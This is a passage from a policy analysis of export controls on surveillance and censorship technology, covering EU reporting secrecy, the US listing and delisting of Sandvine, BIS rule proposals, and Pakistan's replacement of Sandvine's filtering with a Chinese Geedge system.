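Outsiders can rarely check decisions like these because of how governments report them. The regulation requires the annual report to include the number of applications by item, the member state, the destinations and the decisions. The January 2024 reporting guidelines, which Respectus reproduces, instead present destinations separately from items and give decisions only as an EU-wide total. Experts from the national licensing authorities wrote these guidelines in a group chaired by the Commission, so the authorities that make the decisions helped determine what the public can see about them.

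Human Rights Watch argues that the guidelines defeat the purpose of the law. A reader can learn that companies in France and Italy applied to export intrusion software and that there was an application for an export to Azerbaijan, but not whether that application was one of theirs. The guidelines also call for countries to report the value of refused sales but not of approved surveillance exports, which makes the industry's lost sales easier to see than its earnings. The totals may also be incomplete, because Sweden's authority withheld information on applications and authorisations for 2022 from the Commission on grounds of secrecy.

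The Commission replied to Human Rights Watch that only a few companies were exporting such items when it adopted the guidelines. Combining the data could therefore reveal a company's identity or breach commercial confidentiality. According to the guidelines, detailed figures could also undercut restrictive decisions, because a competitor elsewhere that learns of one country's refusal may offer to supply the customer instead.

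Human Rights Watch answers that the figures would contain no company names, and that the confidentiality provision cited by the Commission governs what member states send to the Commission rather than what the Commission publishes. It also argues that EU rules on statistics do not protect this kind of data. That last point is not entirely convincing, because those rules also protect companies that readers could identify indirectly. If a country has only one maker of internet surveillance systems, anyone who knows the market could identify the seller from a row listing the country, the item and the destination.

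But this is a reason to withhold some rows, not to separate items from destinations throughout the data. Telecommunications interception systems accounted for 233 applications from companies in ten countries, so many of those rows would probably not identify anyone. The Commission could also publish the details after a delay, when a competitor could no longer use them to take over a refused sale.

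The Commission has also defended this secrecy outside its own reports. When two national authorities asked how to answer Human Rights Watch's requests, the Commission sent them text for a refusal, which they copied almost word for word. The Commission also refused to release the data, partly because member states had sent it through an encrypted system.

### The evaluation that began in 2026

The regulation requires the Commission to review how the rules have worked. On 25 June 2026 the Commission announced that it had begun this evaluation and would open a public consultation and separate consultations for specialists in the first half of July (European Commission, *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports*, 2026). The evaluation covers the whole regulation, so the Commission will have to divide its attention between surveillance and other subjects,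 such as the coordination of national control lists.

SIPRI had already suggested how to make Article 5 easier to apply. It proposed that the Commission, Parliament, governments and civil society groups develop case studies, real or fictional, perhaps through tabletop exercises about a difficult sale. It also proposed adding advice on surveillance tools to the EU's guide to arms exports. Sellers would learn more from a worked example about a state-owned operator buying DPI equipment than from another definition of "specially designed".

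Human Rights Watch wants more demanding changes. It would require exporters to assess the human-rights risks of a sale and publish their findings, and governments to report the exporter, the end user, the value and the reasons for each decision. It also urges governments to withhold licences when they find warning signs. Publishing the reasons would make approvals like those for Azerbaijan and Rwanda harder to defend, even if the law still allowed them.

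Neither set of proposals deals directly with the sale of ordinary network equipment to an interior ministry that uses it to block a messaging service. For Article 5 to cover that sale, the EU would have to change the definition of a cyber-surveillance item or extend the clause to other dual-use items, as the Commission proposed in 2016. Industry would presumably raise the same objections.

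## The US listing of Sandvine and the proposed rule on foreign security services

In February 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Sandvine, a maker of deep packet inspection (DPI) equipment, on the Entity List, partly because a government had used its products to block news sites. The European clause would probably not have applied to equipment used only for blocking. Because BIS listed the company, it did not have to define DPI or decide which functions turn a traffic manager into a censorship tool. It removed Sandvine from the list eight months later, after the company had announced new owners and begun to leave 56 countries.

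### Sandvine's equipment in Egypt and Belarus

Sandvine, a company from Waterloo, Ontario, sold telecom operators a product much like the traffic-management box in the earlier examples. TelecomDrive's *Sandvine Enhances its AppLogic Portfolio* describes software that shows operators which applications their subscribers use and what types of content those applications carry. The company, now called AppLogic Networks, still lists its old announcements, including a contract with Telus in Canada, work for Telenet in Belgium and a $21 million order in 2019 from an unnamed operator in the Middle East.

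In 2018 Citizen Lab, the Toronto research group that had found Blue Coat devices in Syria, reported that equipment matching Sandvine's PacketLogic line was blocking the websites of Human Rights Watch, Al Jazeera and others in Egypt. Sandvine disputed the findings. Citizen Lab later linked Sandvine's technology to several 2023 attempts to hack the phone of Ahmed al-Tantawi, an opposition politician, according to *Egypt*, Shalaby's news report on the listing. When he opened certain unencrypted websites, a device on the network path redirected his phone to a page that tried to install spyware. Operators can use the same kind of redirection to show customers a payment page when their data runs out.

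Belarusian authorities restricted the internet around the disputed presidential election of August 2020, and journalists reported that the authorities had used Sandvine's equipment to block websites. Sandvine cancelled the contract that September and said that someone had inserted custom code into its product to obstruct the flow of information. If the customer added that code after delivery, an official who inspected the product before export could not have found it.

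The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions of Entities, Revisions of Entries, and Removal of an Entity* (2024) mentions only Egypt in its reasons for listing Sandvine. It states that the company supplied DPI technology to the Egyptian government for "mass web-monitoring and censorship to block news" and for targeting political actors and human-rights activists. *Proceed with caution* (2024), a statement by the digital-rights group Access Now, adds Belarus and Russia to the reasons.

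### The evidence for a listing

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on the Entity List. It can add a party by majority vote if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS does not have to give notice or invite comments before it publishes the listing.

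The committee can list a company without finding that anyone broke the law. Lew and Urquidi (2024), in *Implementing Human Rights Due Diligence*, point out that BIS gave no indication that Sandvine's Egyptian sales had been illegal. BIS publicly explained the facts in a single sentence that named no products, dates or contracts. The officials may have had much more information. According to Access Now's *More accountability*, Access Now had given American policymakers evidence about Sandvine over several years and had campaigned with the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights. But the notice does not show which evidence persuaded the committee.

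BIS made human rights an explicit ground for listing in its regulations only in 2023. It described this as confirming a longstanding policy and cited a 2022 appeals court decision that had affirmed its authority, according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. By July 2024 BIS had listed 103 entities on human-rights grounds. This is a small share of all listings, since Lew and Urquidi count 519 additions in 2022 alone.

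### What the listing cut off

From 27 February 2024, the listing required anyone supplying Sandvine with goods, software or technology subject to American export rules to get a licence, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. It did not require Sandvine to get a licence for its own sales to Egypt. The listing covered Sandvine's addresses in Canada, India, Japan, Malaysia, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates.

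| Transaction | Effect of the listing |
|---|---|
| An American company ships processors to Sandvine in Canada | Needs a licence, which BIS will probably refuse |
| A Japanese distributor resells American network cards to Sandvine in Malaysia | Needs a licence, which BIS will probably refuse |
| Sandvine sells its own software to an Egyptian operator | No new licence requirement |
| An Egyptian engineer enters a new blocking rule | None |

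The third row needs a qualification because American rules also apply to some foreign products with enough controlled American content. A particular Sandvine product might therefore have needed a licence for a particular country both before and after the listing. The listing did not freeze Sandvine's assets or stop American operators from buying its products, which Treasury sanctions could have done. But an American operator that returned a faulty device to Canada for repair would have been exporting it to a listed party.

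The restriction applied to everything subject to American export rules, so BIS did not need a technical description of the items. Even an ordinary server required a licence if it was going to Sandvine. The company could not avoid the restriction by changing a product's throughput, removing its storage or selling it as a service-quality tool, which might have worked under some possible item-based controls.

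A listing puts far more pressure on a supplier than refusing it a single licence. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year, $10 million of it from repressive governments. If officials refuse a licence for one $2 million sale, the company loses $2 million and may well apply again for the next one. A listing puts the whole $100 million at risk, because the company uses American components and software to serve all its customers. It can save most of its business by giving up the $10 million. A listing puts less pressure on a company that can buy its components elsewhere, or that earns most of its money from repressive governments.

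The listing's cost to Sandvine is unclear. BNN Bloomberg described it as an effective ban on obtaining American technology, and Lew and Urquidi think it undoubtedly hurt the business, but neither gives a figure. Sandvine announced new owners and fresh capital in September 2024, and a comprehensive restructuring later that year. The listing probably contributed to both, but leaving 56 countries must also have reduced the company's revenue, and the public announcements do not separate the two effects.

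The rule was very predictable for Sandvine's suppliers, who only had to check for a name on a list. But Sandvine and its competitors had no regulation specifying which sales to which governments would lead to a listing, so a company that had sold similar equipment to Egypt could not tell whether it would be next. This vagueness may deter more sales than a precise rule would, including some harmless ones.

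### Removal after eight months

A listed company can ask BIS to remove it from the list. BIS estimates that preparing the request takes 15 hours, which cannot include the time a company needs to reform. The same committee reviews the request and can remove a company that no longer poses a significant risk. Removal requires a unanimous vote, so any one department can block it.

The committee agreed to remove Sandvine in October 2024. The notice, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* (2024), refers only to the information BIS received and the committee's review. A press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), gives the reasons. Sandvine had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving another 24. It had also added human-rights experts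 to its leadership, created an ethics committee to vet business decisions and promised part of its profits to protecting human rights. Export Compliance Daily (2024) adds that the company planned to hire a senior adviser who would report to its board and a new human-rights subcommittee.

Sandvine (2024) said it had made these changes in consultation with the Commerce and State departments. Officials had therefore discussed with the company what the reform should look like, as well as judging the result. Matthew Borman, a senior Commerce official, called the case a clear example of how the list could "shape corporate behavior".

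The Egyptian government was the customer that had prompted the restriction, and Egypt was among the 24 countries that Sandvine had not yet left. According to Lew and Urquidi, Sandvine's service to that government was due to end on 31 March 2025, more than five months after BIS lifted the restriction.

Access Now welcomed the reforms but objected that the removal came too soon. Sandvine had announced its plans about a month earlier, and the group argued that promises in a press release were not enough. It asked the government to publish criteria for removal and to set a probation period with regular public reports. A company that had not complied by the end of that period would go back on the list. The group also wanted Sandvine to name the governments it had stopped serving and those it still served.

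On 31 October, the Committee to Protect Journalists and 27 other organisations and experts wrote to Sandvine to ask for stronger oversight, more transparency and remedies for people its earlier sales had harmed (CPJ, 2024). Nora Younis, editor of Al-Manassa, an Egyptian news site that was still blocked, asked where the apology to the Egyptian people was.

There is a reasonable case for removing a company from the Entity List before it has finished its reforms. Investors may refuse to fund a company that is still on the list, and it cannot complete expensive reforms without them. If the company breaks its commitments, a majority vote is enough to relist it. The threat of relisting works only if officials find out about the breach. BIS said that the Commerce and State departments would closely monitor Sandvine's commitments, but it did not publish a timetable, a reporting duty or a test for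 relisting, all of which Access Now's proposal would have supplied.

### The company and the equipment it left behind

In March 2025, Sandvine completed its restructuring, took the name AppLogic Networks, and announced a new chief executive and board. It said it would concentrate on democratic markets. The old corporation remained a separate entity to close down the remaining business elsewhere. In early 2026, AppLogic Networks reported that Sandvine Corporation had completed its exit from "over 20 non-democracies" on 31 December 2025, in consultation with the US government.

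That roughly matches the 24 exits outstanding in October 2024. The update does not name the countries, so outsiders cannot check each exit. AppLogic also reported a new human-rights due diligence policy and compulsory training, but it was still looking for an organisation to receive 1% of its annual profits. It became an observer of the Global Network Initiative, a forum of companies, investors, academics and rights groups, in November 2025 and a full member in 2026.

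The company now runs what amounts to a private embargo on non-democratic countries. Tate (2026), the company's ethics chief, argued in *AppLogic Networks responds to investor guide on high-risk technologies* that the most effective safeguard was "to simply not sell" these capabilities in such countries, combined with checks on customers elsewhere. Sales staff can follow this policy easily because they don't have to predict what an operator will do in two years. But it also denies ordinary traffic management to people in dozens of countries, a broader restriction than BIS could have achieved by refusing licences for specific abuses. Access Now pointed out that governments in democracies can misuse the technology too. The Business & Human Rights Centre asked AppLogic about its safeguards and noted that the company did not answer all the Centre's due diligence questions.

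Customers don't have to return DPI equipment when its supplier leaves. Access Now asked Sandvine to disable the censorship and surveillance functions of equipment that customers kept using after their contracts ended, which Sandvine had not publicly promised to do. Even without updates, the equipment can keep blocking a news site that an engineer added years ago. A customer can also switch suppliers, as Pakistan did by turning to a Chinese company. The listing shows that the United States could change how Sandvine did business, but it is much weaker evidence that people in Egypt gained access to more news.

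### Subsidiaries of listed companies

BIS's suspended affiliates rule was meant to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. It covers any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. If one listed company owned 30% of a distributor and another owned 20%, sellers would have to treat the distributor as listed, even though neither owner controlled it alone.

The rule covers a listed company's majority-owned foreign subsidiaries, wherever they are, but not its owners. Had it been in force in 2024, it would have applied to Sandvine's subsidiaries but not its investors. It also requires an exporter that knows a customer has a listed shareholder to find out how large the share is. If the exporter cannot find out, it must get a licence or identify an exception before shipping. Ownership records are poor in many countries, so this could take considerable work even for a harmless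 sale.

The United States suspended the rule after it had been in force for about six weeks. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the latest extension of the suspension, to January 2027, to the trade truce with China. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China also extended its own suspension of restrictions on 16 American companies, for two months from 10 November 2026.

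BIS has not withdrawn the rule. It said in its November 2026 notice that it would consider public comments in later rulemaking, and a final version is on the Commerce Department's agenda. Exporters have to decide whether to pay for ownership checks when the requirement may take effect in January or be dropped in the next round of trade talks. The two governments' negotiations have affected the rule's timing more than any published evidence about how often listed companies use subsidiaries to evade controls.

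### From named companies to classes of customer

Officials can list only parties they have already identified, even if the restrictions also cover those parties' subsidiaries. In July 2024, while Sandvine was still listed, BIS proposed to require licences for sales to whole classes of foreign customers. Congress had widened BIS's powers in December 2022 to cover Americans' activities relating to foreign military, security and intelligence services. The proposed rules would restrict supplies to agencies that might use surveillance equipment, whereas the Sandvine listing restricted supplies to a company that made it.

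The Bureau of Industry and Security set out its proposal on security services in one notice (2024) and covered the military and intelligence classes in a companion notice (2024).

| Class | Who would belong to it | Countries | Items needing a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military end users | Armed forces and anyone performing their functions, including mercenaries | Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Everything subject to US export rules |
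| Military-support end users | Anyone whose work supports military uses, such as making or repairing weapons | Same as above | Items on the US control list |
| Intelligence end users | Government intelligence agencies and those working for them | 45 countries, including Belarus, Egypt and Pakistan | Everything subject to US export rules |
| Foreign-security end users | Bodies that can arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, and those performing such functions | Countries under a US arms embargo, state sponsors of terrorism and countries under a US trade embargo | Items on the US control list |

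The foreign-security class is the most relevant to DPI. It would include police and security bodies, from national ministries to town police forces. Prisons, labour camps, forensic laboratories, data centres and private contractors could also belong to it. BIS left out civilian fire, ambulance and rescue services, but promised case-by-case review where a country combines them with the police.

Under the proposed rule, an exporter would need a licence if it knew, as US export rules broadly define knowledge, that a listed item was intended even in part for a foreign security service. If officials found that the sale carried an unacceptable risk of human-rights abuse, they would apply a presumption of denial. BIS could also require a licence for an unlisted item by informing the exporter of a risk.

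Under this proposal, an American company would need a licence to sell the traffic-management box directly to the interior ministry of Belarus, which is under an American arms embargo, if the box was on the control list, for instance because of its encryption. Because the ministry has the power to arrest people, the company would need the licence whether the ministry wanted the box for surveillance or only for blocking a messaging service. The proposal therefore avoids the main gap in the European clause.

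The proposed rule less clearly covers a sale to a telephone company. The operator cannot arrest anyone, but it might be performing a monitoring function for the ministry. If it only drops traffic on the ministry's orders, an exporter could argue that this is not monitoring. Whether the operator fits the definition of a covered customer would then depend on the old question of whether blocking counts as surveillance. The exporter's argument would be weaker if it knew that the ministry would control the equipment through a central console.

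The proposal would not have covered Sandvine's Egyptian business well. Egypt is not under an American arms embargo, so its police would fall outside the foreign-security class. The intelligence proposal includes Egypt, but only for intelligence agencies and bodies working on their behalf. Both proposals also depend mainly on American jurisdiction over the item, and software that Sandvine wrote in Canada or Sweden might have fallen outside that jurisdiction. The Entity List could put pressure on Sandvine without jurisdiction over what it sold.

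BIS wanted to control support as well as goods. Americans would need a licence to support a foreign security body, but only if BIS had put that body on the Entity List with a special footnote. For example, an American engineer could need a licence to configure a Swedish-made DPI system for a listed police agency. This part of the proposal would be easier to comply with because BIS would have to name the agency first, so the engineer would not have to judge whether a customer met a general definition.

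### Objections from exporters

In 2020 BIS had asked the public how it should control surveillance technology, and 11 of the 22 comments favoured controls on uses and users over lists of items. Exporters argued that the products were often widespread and had many uses, so a list would either cover too much or soon go out of date. They feared that a broad list would hold back innovation and weaken America's technological lead. If BIS had to act, they preferred restrictions on particular customers.

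European technology companies had made nearly the opposite complaint, that the Commission's proposed catch-all required them to judge a buyer's future conduct. The two positions can be reconciled. A company can easily follow a control on users if the government publishes their names, but it still faces much of that uncertainty if the government publishes only a definition.

The 2024 proposal relied mainly on a broad definition. Many public bodies have the authority to "monitor" something, so a literal reading could include a tax office or an environmental inspectorate, neither of which has much to do with repression. The law firm Gibson Dunn warned in *Proposed Rules Call for Significant Restrictions on Facial Recognition Technologies* (2024) that the breadth of the proposals would require many companies to strengthen their compliance programmes.

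BIS expected the foreign-security rule to produce fewer than 200 licence applications. That may be realistic, because American rules already restricted most sales to several of the countries it would cover, including Iran, North Korea and Cuba. But the estimate leaves out the time companies would spend checking customers only to find that no licence was needed, and the sales they would abandon rather than check.

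### Facial recognition and a new item control

Alongside the controls on users, BIS proposed an item-based control on facial recognition. It would add facial recognition systems, and software specially designed to match faces, to entries that already cover police equipment such as fingerprint analysers. The control would apply to exports to every country marked for this type of crime control on BIS's chart, regardless of the buyer.

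Some respondents to the 2020 inquiry had warned against such a control, noting that carmakers use the technology to recognise drivers and airports use it for safety. Others described governments that used it to track people and link their movements to biometric profiles. BIS tried to separate these uses by exempting systems that only confirm whether a person may open a phone, a car or a building.

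The drafting shows how hard this is. BIS explained that the control applies to systems specially designed for mass surveillance and scanning crowds, but the proposed list entry covers "facial recognition systems" with some exemptions. Although a shop's system for spotting known thieves is not designed for mass surveillance, it identifies people rather than letting them in, so it could need a licence under the list entry but not under the explanation.

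BIS extended the deadline for comments on its proposal about foreign security services and facial recognition from 27 September to 15 October 2024 (Federal Register, *Export Administration Regulations*, 2024). The proposal received 17 comments, compared with almost 300 on the 2015 proposal about surveillance and intrusion software.

More than two years later, the proposals have not become law. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's July 2026 summary of the Commerce Department's agenda lists a proposed rule on military and intelligence users among the actions expected within a year. This suggests that BIS may publish a new proposal instead of finishing the old one. The summary does not list the foreign-security or facial-recognition rule. BIS may have dropped it without an announcement, or the firm may have left it out.

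BIS has planned another item-based control, on "telecommunications network surveillance systems, equipment or components meeting specified parameters". It said that this and several unrelated controls came from extensive discussions with international partners, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). BIS had aimed to issue the rule in July 2025, but by July 2026 the rule was listed in the regulatory agenda under long-term actions, which the department does not expect to act on within 12 months. The agenda does not include the parameters, so a maker of DPI equipment cannot yet tell whether its products would need a licence.

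## Pakistan's national firewall after its Western supplier left

Pakistan built its first nationwide filtering system with Sandvine's equipment. Sandvine left the country in 2023, and before the end of that year Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, had a more capable system running in its place. The change is a test of whether restraining one supplier limits what a government can do.

The test is possible because investigators for Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) had two sets of records. They searched commercial shipment databases to find out who had supplied Pakistan, and they had more than 100,000 internal Geedge documents that leaked in 2024. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that journalists and rights groups spent almost a year reviewing the documents. InterSecLab, a digital forensics laboratory, did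 much of the technical work. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* reports that about 600 gigabytes of files, including source code, became public in September 2025.

### From Sandvine to Geedge

In 2012 five companies, including Sandvine, said they would not bid for a national system to block web addresses in Pakistan, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan*. By June 2013, Citizen Lab's *O Pakistan, We Stand on Guard for Thee* (2013) had found products from Netsweeper, another Canadian company, filtering political and social websites on the network of Pakistan's largest telecom company.

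Despite its earlier refusal, Sandvine was shipping equipment to Pakistan by 2017 at the latest, through three local companies that had worked for the government. The telecom regulator, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, issued a tender for a Web Monitoring System in 2018. Amnesty International dates the first version of the system to that year, though Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, gives 2019. The regulator wanted the system to search the web for keywords and block "immoral" content. The technology was not good enough for that, but it could block websites and slow traffic.

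The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall* (2025) reports that Sandvine left Pakistan in 2023 amid growing scrutiny of its work there. The United States did not list the company until February 2024, so the listing cannot have caused its departure. The case therefore shows what happens when a supplier withdraws, whatever its reasons, and is only indirect evidence about export controls.

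Geedge was founded in Hainan in 2018. Its chief scientist is Fang Binxing, known as the "father of the Great Firewall", and many of its engineers came from a state laboratory that works on China's own filtering. Its main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, performs deep packet inspection (DPI). Ablove, Walker and colleagues examined the leaked code in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (2026) and found that China uses the technology at home. Risky Business' *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* describes the gateway as one of the Great Firewall's three known filtering systems.

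A leaked status report from 8 December 2023 places Geedge's system at four points in Pakistan: an international gateway in Karachi, two telephone exchanges and a landing station for undersea cables. Its list of web addresses had 650,000 entries. According to Amnesty International, the system can block virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around censorship, and can show which phone and SIM card visited a website. It can also read unencrypted email and insert spyware into unencrypted web pages.

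According to Lantern's *Pakistan*, a collection of notes that a language model extracted from the leak, four mobile operators supply login records, which the software uses to match each connection to a phone number within about a second. The authorities can then write a blocking rule for a particular subscriber. The Wassenaar entry on internet surveillance treats watching people and blocking traffic as separate functions, but this system uses the results of surveillance to target blocking.

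How much of this was new is less clear, because the leak describes Geedge's system in far more detail than any public source describes Sandvine's Pakistani installation. A function that appears only in the Geedge documents may also have existed before. For example, Sandvine's installation may already have been able to inject spyware, since Citizen Lab had linked the company's technology to spyware injection in Egypt. The new system also had faults. At one Pakistani site, forged resets failed to break connections when a device received traffic in only one direction, and encryption hid the addresses in roughly a quarter to a third of email sessions.

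Lantern's notes cite a Geedge timeline that lists a project won in a "South Asian country" in May 2021. The timeline does not name Pakistan, but other documents are consistent with it being the country. If it was, Pakistan chose its next supplier about two years before Sandvine left, and the departure may only have sped up a change already under way.

### Which controls could have reached each part

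Geedge sold the complete system, but other companies supplied parts of it. The table also includes Pakistan's separate wiretapping system, which relies on European software.

| Part and supplier | Technical list | End-use clause | Customer listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering software from Geedge, China | Only a Chinese one | Only a Chinese one | Could restrict Geedge's purchases, but not its sales |
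| Servers from New H3C, China | No, they are ordinary servers | Only a Chinese one | Only if foreign rules applied to the servers |
| Fibre taps from Niagara Networks, United States | Unlikely | Probably not under current American rules | Yes, if the buyer was listed |
| Licensing software from Thales, France | Perhaps, because of encryption | Probably not | Yes, if sanctions barred supplies to Geedge |
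| Sandvine devices already in Pakistan | Too late | Too late | Could restrict only spare parts and support |
| Wiretapping software from Utimaco, Germany | Uncertain | Probably, from September 2021 | Yes, if the buyer was listed |

China does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and European and American controls do not generally apply to software that a Chinese company writes and sells itself. Geedge almost certainly knew how its software was being used. Jamestown Foundation reports that clients set their own censorship rules, while Geedge supplies the capabilities and adds features through software updates. Its job advertisements offered postings of three to six months in countries including Pakistan. Geedge did not reply to The Globe and Mail's questions.

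A control list can do little about general-purpose hardware such as servers. Trade records show that ELINC China, a subsidiary of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation, shipped H3C R4900 servers to a Pakistani company called ELC Solutions. Similar-looking servers appear in leaked screenshots from Pakistan. A technical description that covered these servers would also cover those in an ordinary company's data centre.

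ELINC may have known what the servers were for, because Amnesty International reports that Fang started Geedge while doing research at ELINC's parent company. Another subsidiary of that parent, CEIEC, had exported filtering technology to Venezuela, and the first Trump administration blacklisted CEIEC. The blacklisting did not affect ELINC, and it would not have done so even under the suspended American rule on affiliates, because CEIEC does not own ELINC.

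Geedge has also bought hardware outside China. In April 2026 InterSecLab reported that ADLINK, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had shipped 1,708 network appliances to Geedge in 2019 and 2020. The appliances ended up in Kazakhstan's censorship system, according to *MADLink (Mandarin Translation) is Live* (2026) and Hioe (2026). ADLINK could have learned from public sources who Geedge's chief scientist was, but learning that the appliances were going to Kazakhstan would have been much harder because the customer was in China. Listing Geedge would have removed the need to find out, although an American listing would have bound ADLINK only if American rules applied to the appliances.

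Niagara's fibre taps copy the traffic on a cable so that other equipment can examine it. Banks use such equipment to monitor their own networks, and the taps do not analyse or index anything themselves, so the Wassenaar entry would not normally cover them. According to Inkstick, Niagara told Amnesty International that "oftentimes we do not know the end customers". RNZ (2025) reports that Niagara told Reuters it follows American export rules and sells only tapping and aggregation equipment.

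That reply is probably adequate under the American rules, which let an exporter rely on what a customer says unless something looks suspicious. But Amnesty International found the Pakistani shipments in databases open to any subscriber, and both Niagara and officials could have used the same databases to check where Niagara's products went. A check in 2023 might still have come too late, because Geedge reused taps from the Sandvine system.

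BIS's 2024 proposal on intelligence agencies includes Pakistan, but it might not have covered the network taps. Because the telecom regulator runs the filter, a seller could argue that the customer was not an intelligence agency.

### The French licensing software

Thales supplied Geedge with software that checks whether a customer has paid to use a program. Licensing looks like a promising point of control, because a supplier may still be able to refuse to renew a licence long after it can no longer recover a server. Amnesty International says that Geedge's machines and software will not run without the Thales component. Thales acknowledged that Geedge was a client but denied that Geedge's product depends on its software, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025).

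A leaked entry quoted by Lantern (2026) records that a licence at the Pakistani site expired on 21 October 2023, but the system still obtained authorisation from a licence server and kept running. The server may have used Thales technology, so the entry does not settle the dispute in Thales's favour, but it suggests that an expired licence would not automatically switch off the filter. Geedge could presumably also write its own replacement for the licensing software, which protects its revenue and plays no part in recognising or blocking traffic.

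For the same reason, the software is probably not a cyber-surveillance item under the European clause, even if Thales knew what Geedge sold. Whether the software is controlled is a more pressing question for Myanmar, which is under an EU embargo on monitoring equipment. Info Birmanie, a French campaign group, cites reporting that the junta there held licences for Geedge's gateway in 2024 that also needed Thales software. The embargo covers software for using listed equipment, so officials would have to decide whether software that checks licences counts.

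### Equipment that Sandvine left behind

Early versions of Geedge's system ran partly on Sandvine hardware. A Hamson, one of the local companies that had received Sandvine shipments, helped install and maintain the new system. Amnesty International's *Sombras de control* (2025) concludes from this that exported technology can serve a new censorship system after its original supplier has left.

AppLogic Networks, Sandvine's successor, said it did not know of Geedge and that any reused hardware was off-the-shelf equipment without "any special capability that is unique to Sandvine's solution". This is plausible, because DPI software often runs on standard processors and network cards. If so, a ban on Sandvine's special features would not have prevented the reuse. A contract requiring the operator to return the hardware might have prevented it, but only if someone could enforce the contract in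 Pakistan.

### The wiretapping system

Sandvine's departure did not affect Pakistan's other monitoring system. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) describes this Lawful Intercept Management System, which the regulator requires telecom companies to install. Once an official enters a phone number, the armed forces and intelligence service can listen to calls, read text messages and locate the phone. The system can monitor more than four million people at once, about 2% of the population.

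Utimaco, the German company whose software was part of the planned Syrian monitoring centre, makes the interception software. Datafusion, a company in the United Arab Emirates, supplies the monitoring centres where officials read the results. Trade records show shipments from 2014 to 2024.

Wiretapping equipment has a much narrower purpose than a traffic manager, so an item-based control should work better for it. But Utimaco could argue that its software is a mediation device, which the European list excludes. The EU's human-rights clause is a better fit because a wiretap is normally secret, although the clause did not exist when the shipments began. The clause requires a German exporter to report a sale only if the exporter is aware of the intended abuse.

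Utimaco could have known that Pakistan had a poor record. The evidence about this system became much stronger in 2024, when a court case revealed that security agencies were using it without warrants. A supplier that sent updates after that would struggle to claim it knew of no abuse. Utimaco answered Amnesty International's questions in October 2024 but not a later letter setting out the findings. Datafusion said it sells its centres only to law enforcement and does not make the interception system. The German government refused to tell parliament whether it had licensed the companies' exports.

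### Whether refusing to sell is futile

Pakistan offers a strong case for the view that export controls are futile when other countries will sell. The government replaced a departing supplier within months, kept some of that supplier's hardware and ended up with a system at least as capable. The refusals of 2012 had a similar result, since Netsweeper's filter was running by the following year. If Canada or the United States had forbidden Sandvine's sales in 2023, the ban would probably have changed very little for Pakistani internet users, and a Canadian company would have lost the business to a Chinese one.

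One answer is that even a delay matters, and the refusals may have contributed to one. Pakistan had a web filter by 2013 but got the DPI system only around 2018. Money may have mattered more, however, since Dawn reports that a shortage of funds held up the project after its approval. A refusal in 2018 might not have caused much delay either, because Geedge's timeline records its first foreign contract in September of that year.

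There is no good evidence of any delay in 2023. Lantern's notes describe a fault in Geedge's equipment at a Pakistani site that July, so the new system was already handling traffic by then. The month Sandvine left is not known, so nobody can tell whether there was a gap. A gap might not have protected free expression, because a government without a precise filter may rely more on shutdowns. Pakistan shut down internet access nationwide during protests in May 2023 and during the February 2024 election.

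The cost of switching is also unknown. The first system reportedly cost $15 million (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, *The Global Marketplace of Advanced Surveillance Costs Pakistanis Their Freedoms*, 2025). Press reports say that in November 2023 the government redirected five billion rupees, about $18 million, from a research fund to a digital infrastructure programme. Nobody has shown how much of that money paid for the firewall, and the regulator published no tender for it. But $15 million is only about seven cents per person in a country of 220 million, so even doubling the price would probably not have deterred the government.

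Switching suppliers can also reduce quality. Pakistanis complained of very slow internet in the summer of 2024, and officials later told Al Jazeera about a new firewall built with Chinese technology (*Pakistan tests secret China-like 'firewall' to tighten online surveillance*, 2024). The Week's *Pakistan 'gaslighting' citizens over sudden internet slowdown* reports that the government said it was upgrading its "web management system", but the technology minister denied slowing the internet and blamed VPNs. Even if the new equipment was responsible, the slowdown hurt ordinary users more than the censors.

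The argument from complicity does not depend on evidence of delay or cost. A company can have good reason not to help a government silence its critics even if a competitor will do so, and a government can have good reason not to license the sale. This justifies Sandvine's departure better than any claim about its effects. It also implies that leaving was not enough, because the censors went on using equipment Sandvine had supplied.

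Controls could have more effect if they covered suppliers that Geedge cannot easily replace. Its purchase of 1,708 appliances from Taiwan suggests that it once found foreign hardware useful, but by 2023 it was using Chinese servers in Pakistan. The servers show that Geedge had a domestic alternative for one of the main parts, though comparing two different projects does not prove that it has become less dependent on foreign parts.

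### Government action against Geedge

No government appears to have sanctioned Geedge or put it on an export-control list by late 2026, more than a year after the leak became public. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* called for American economic measures and diplomacy. Amnesty International asked governments to review the export licences they had already granted. The German and Canadian licensing offices acknowledged its letters but did not answer its questions, and the US Commerce Department did not reply before publication. *編輯觀察:台灣對 MADLink 報告的後續反應* (2026), a follow-up to the ADLINK findings, found no company announcement about the shipments in the Taiwanese stock market's disclosure system as of 20 May 2026.

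An American listing would put less pressure on Geedge than it put on Sandvine, which had customers in democracies to protect. Geedge works for regional authorities in China and for governments that want a national firewall, so it has no comparable reason to reform. A listing could still make it harder for Geedge to buy foreign parts, but it would not restrict ELINC's purchases unless officials listed ELINC too.

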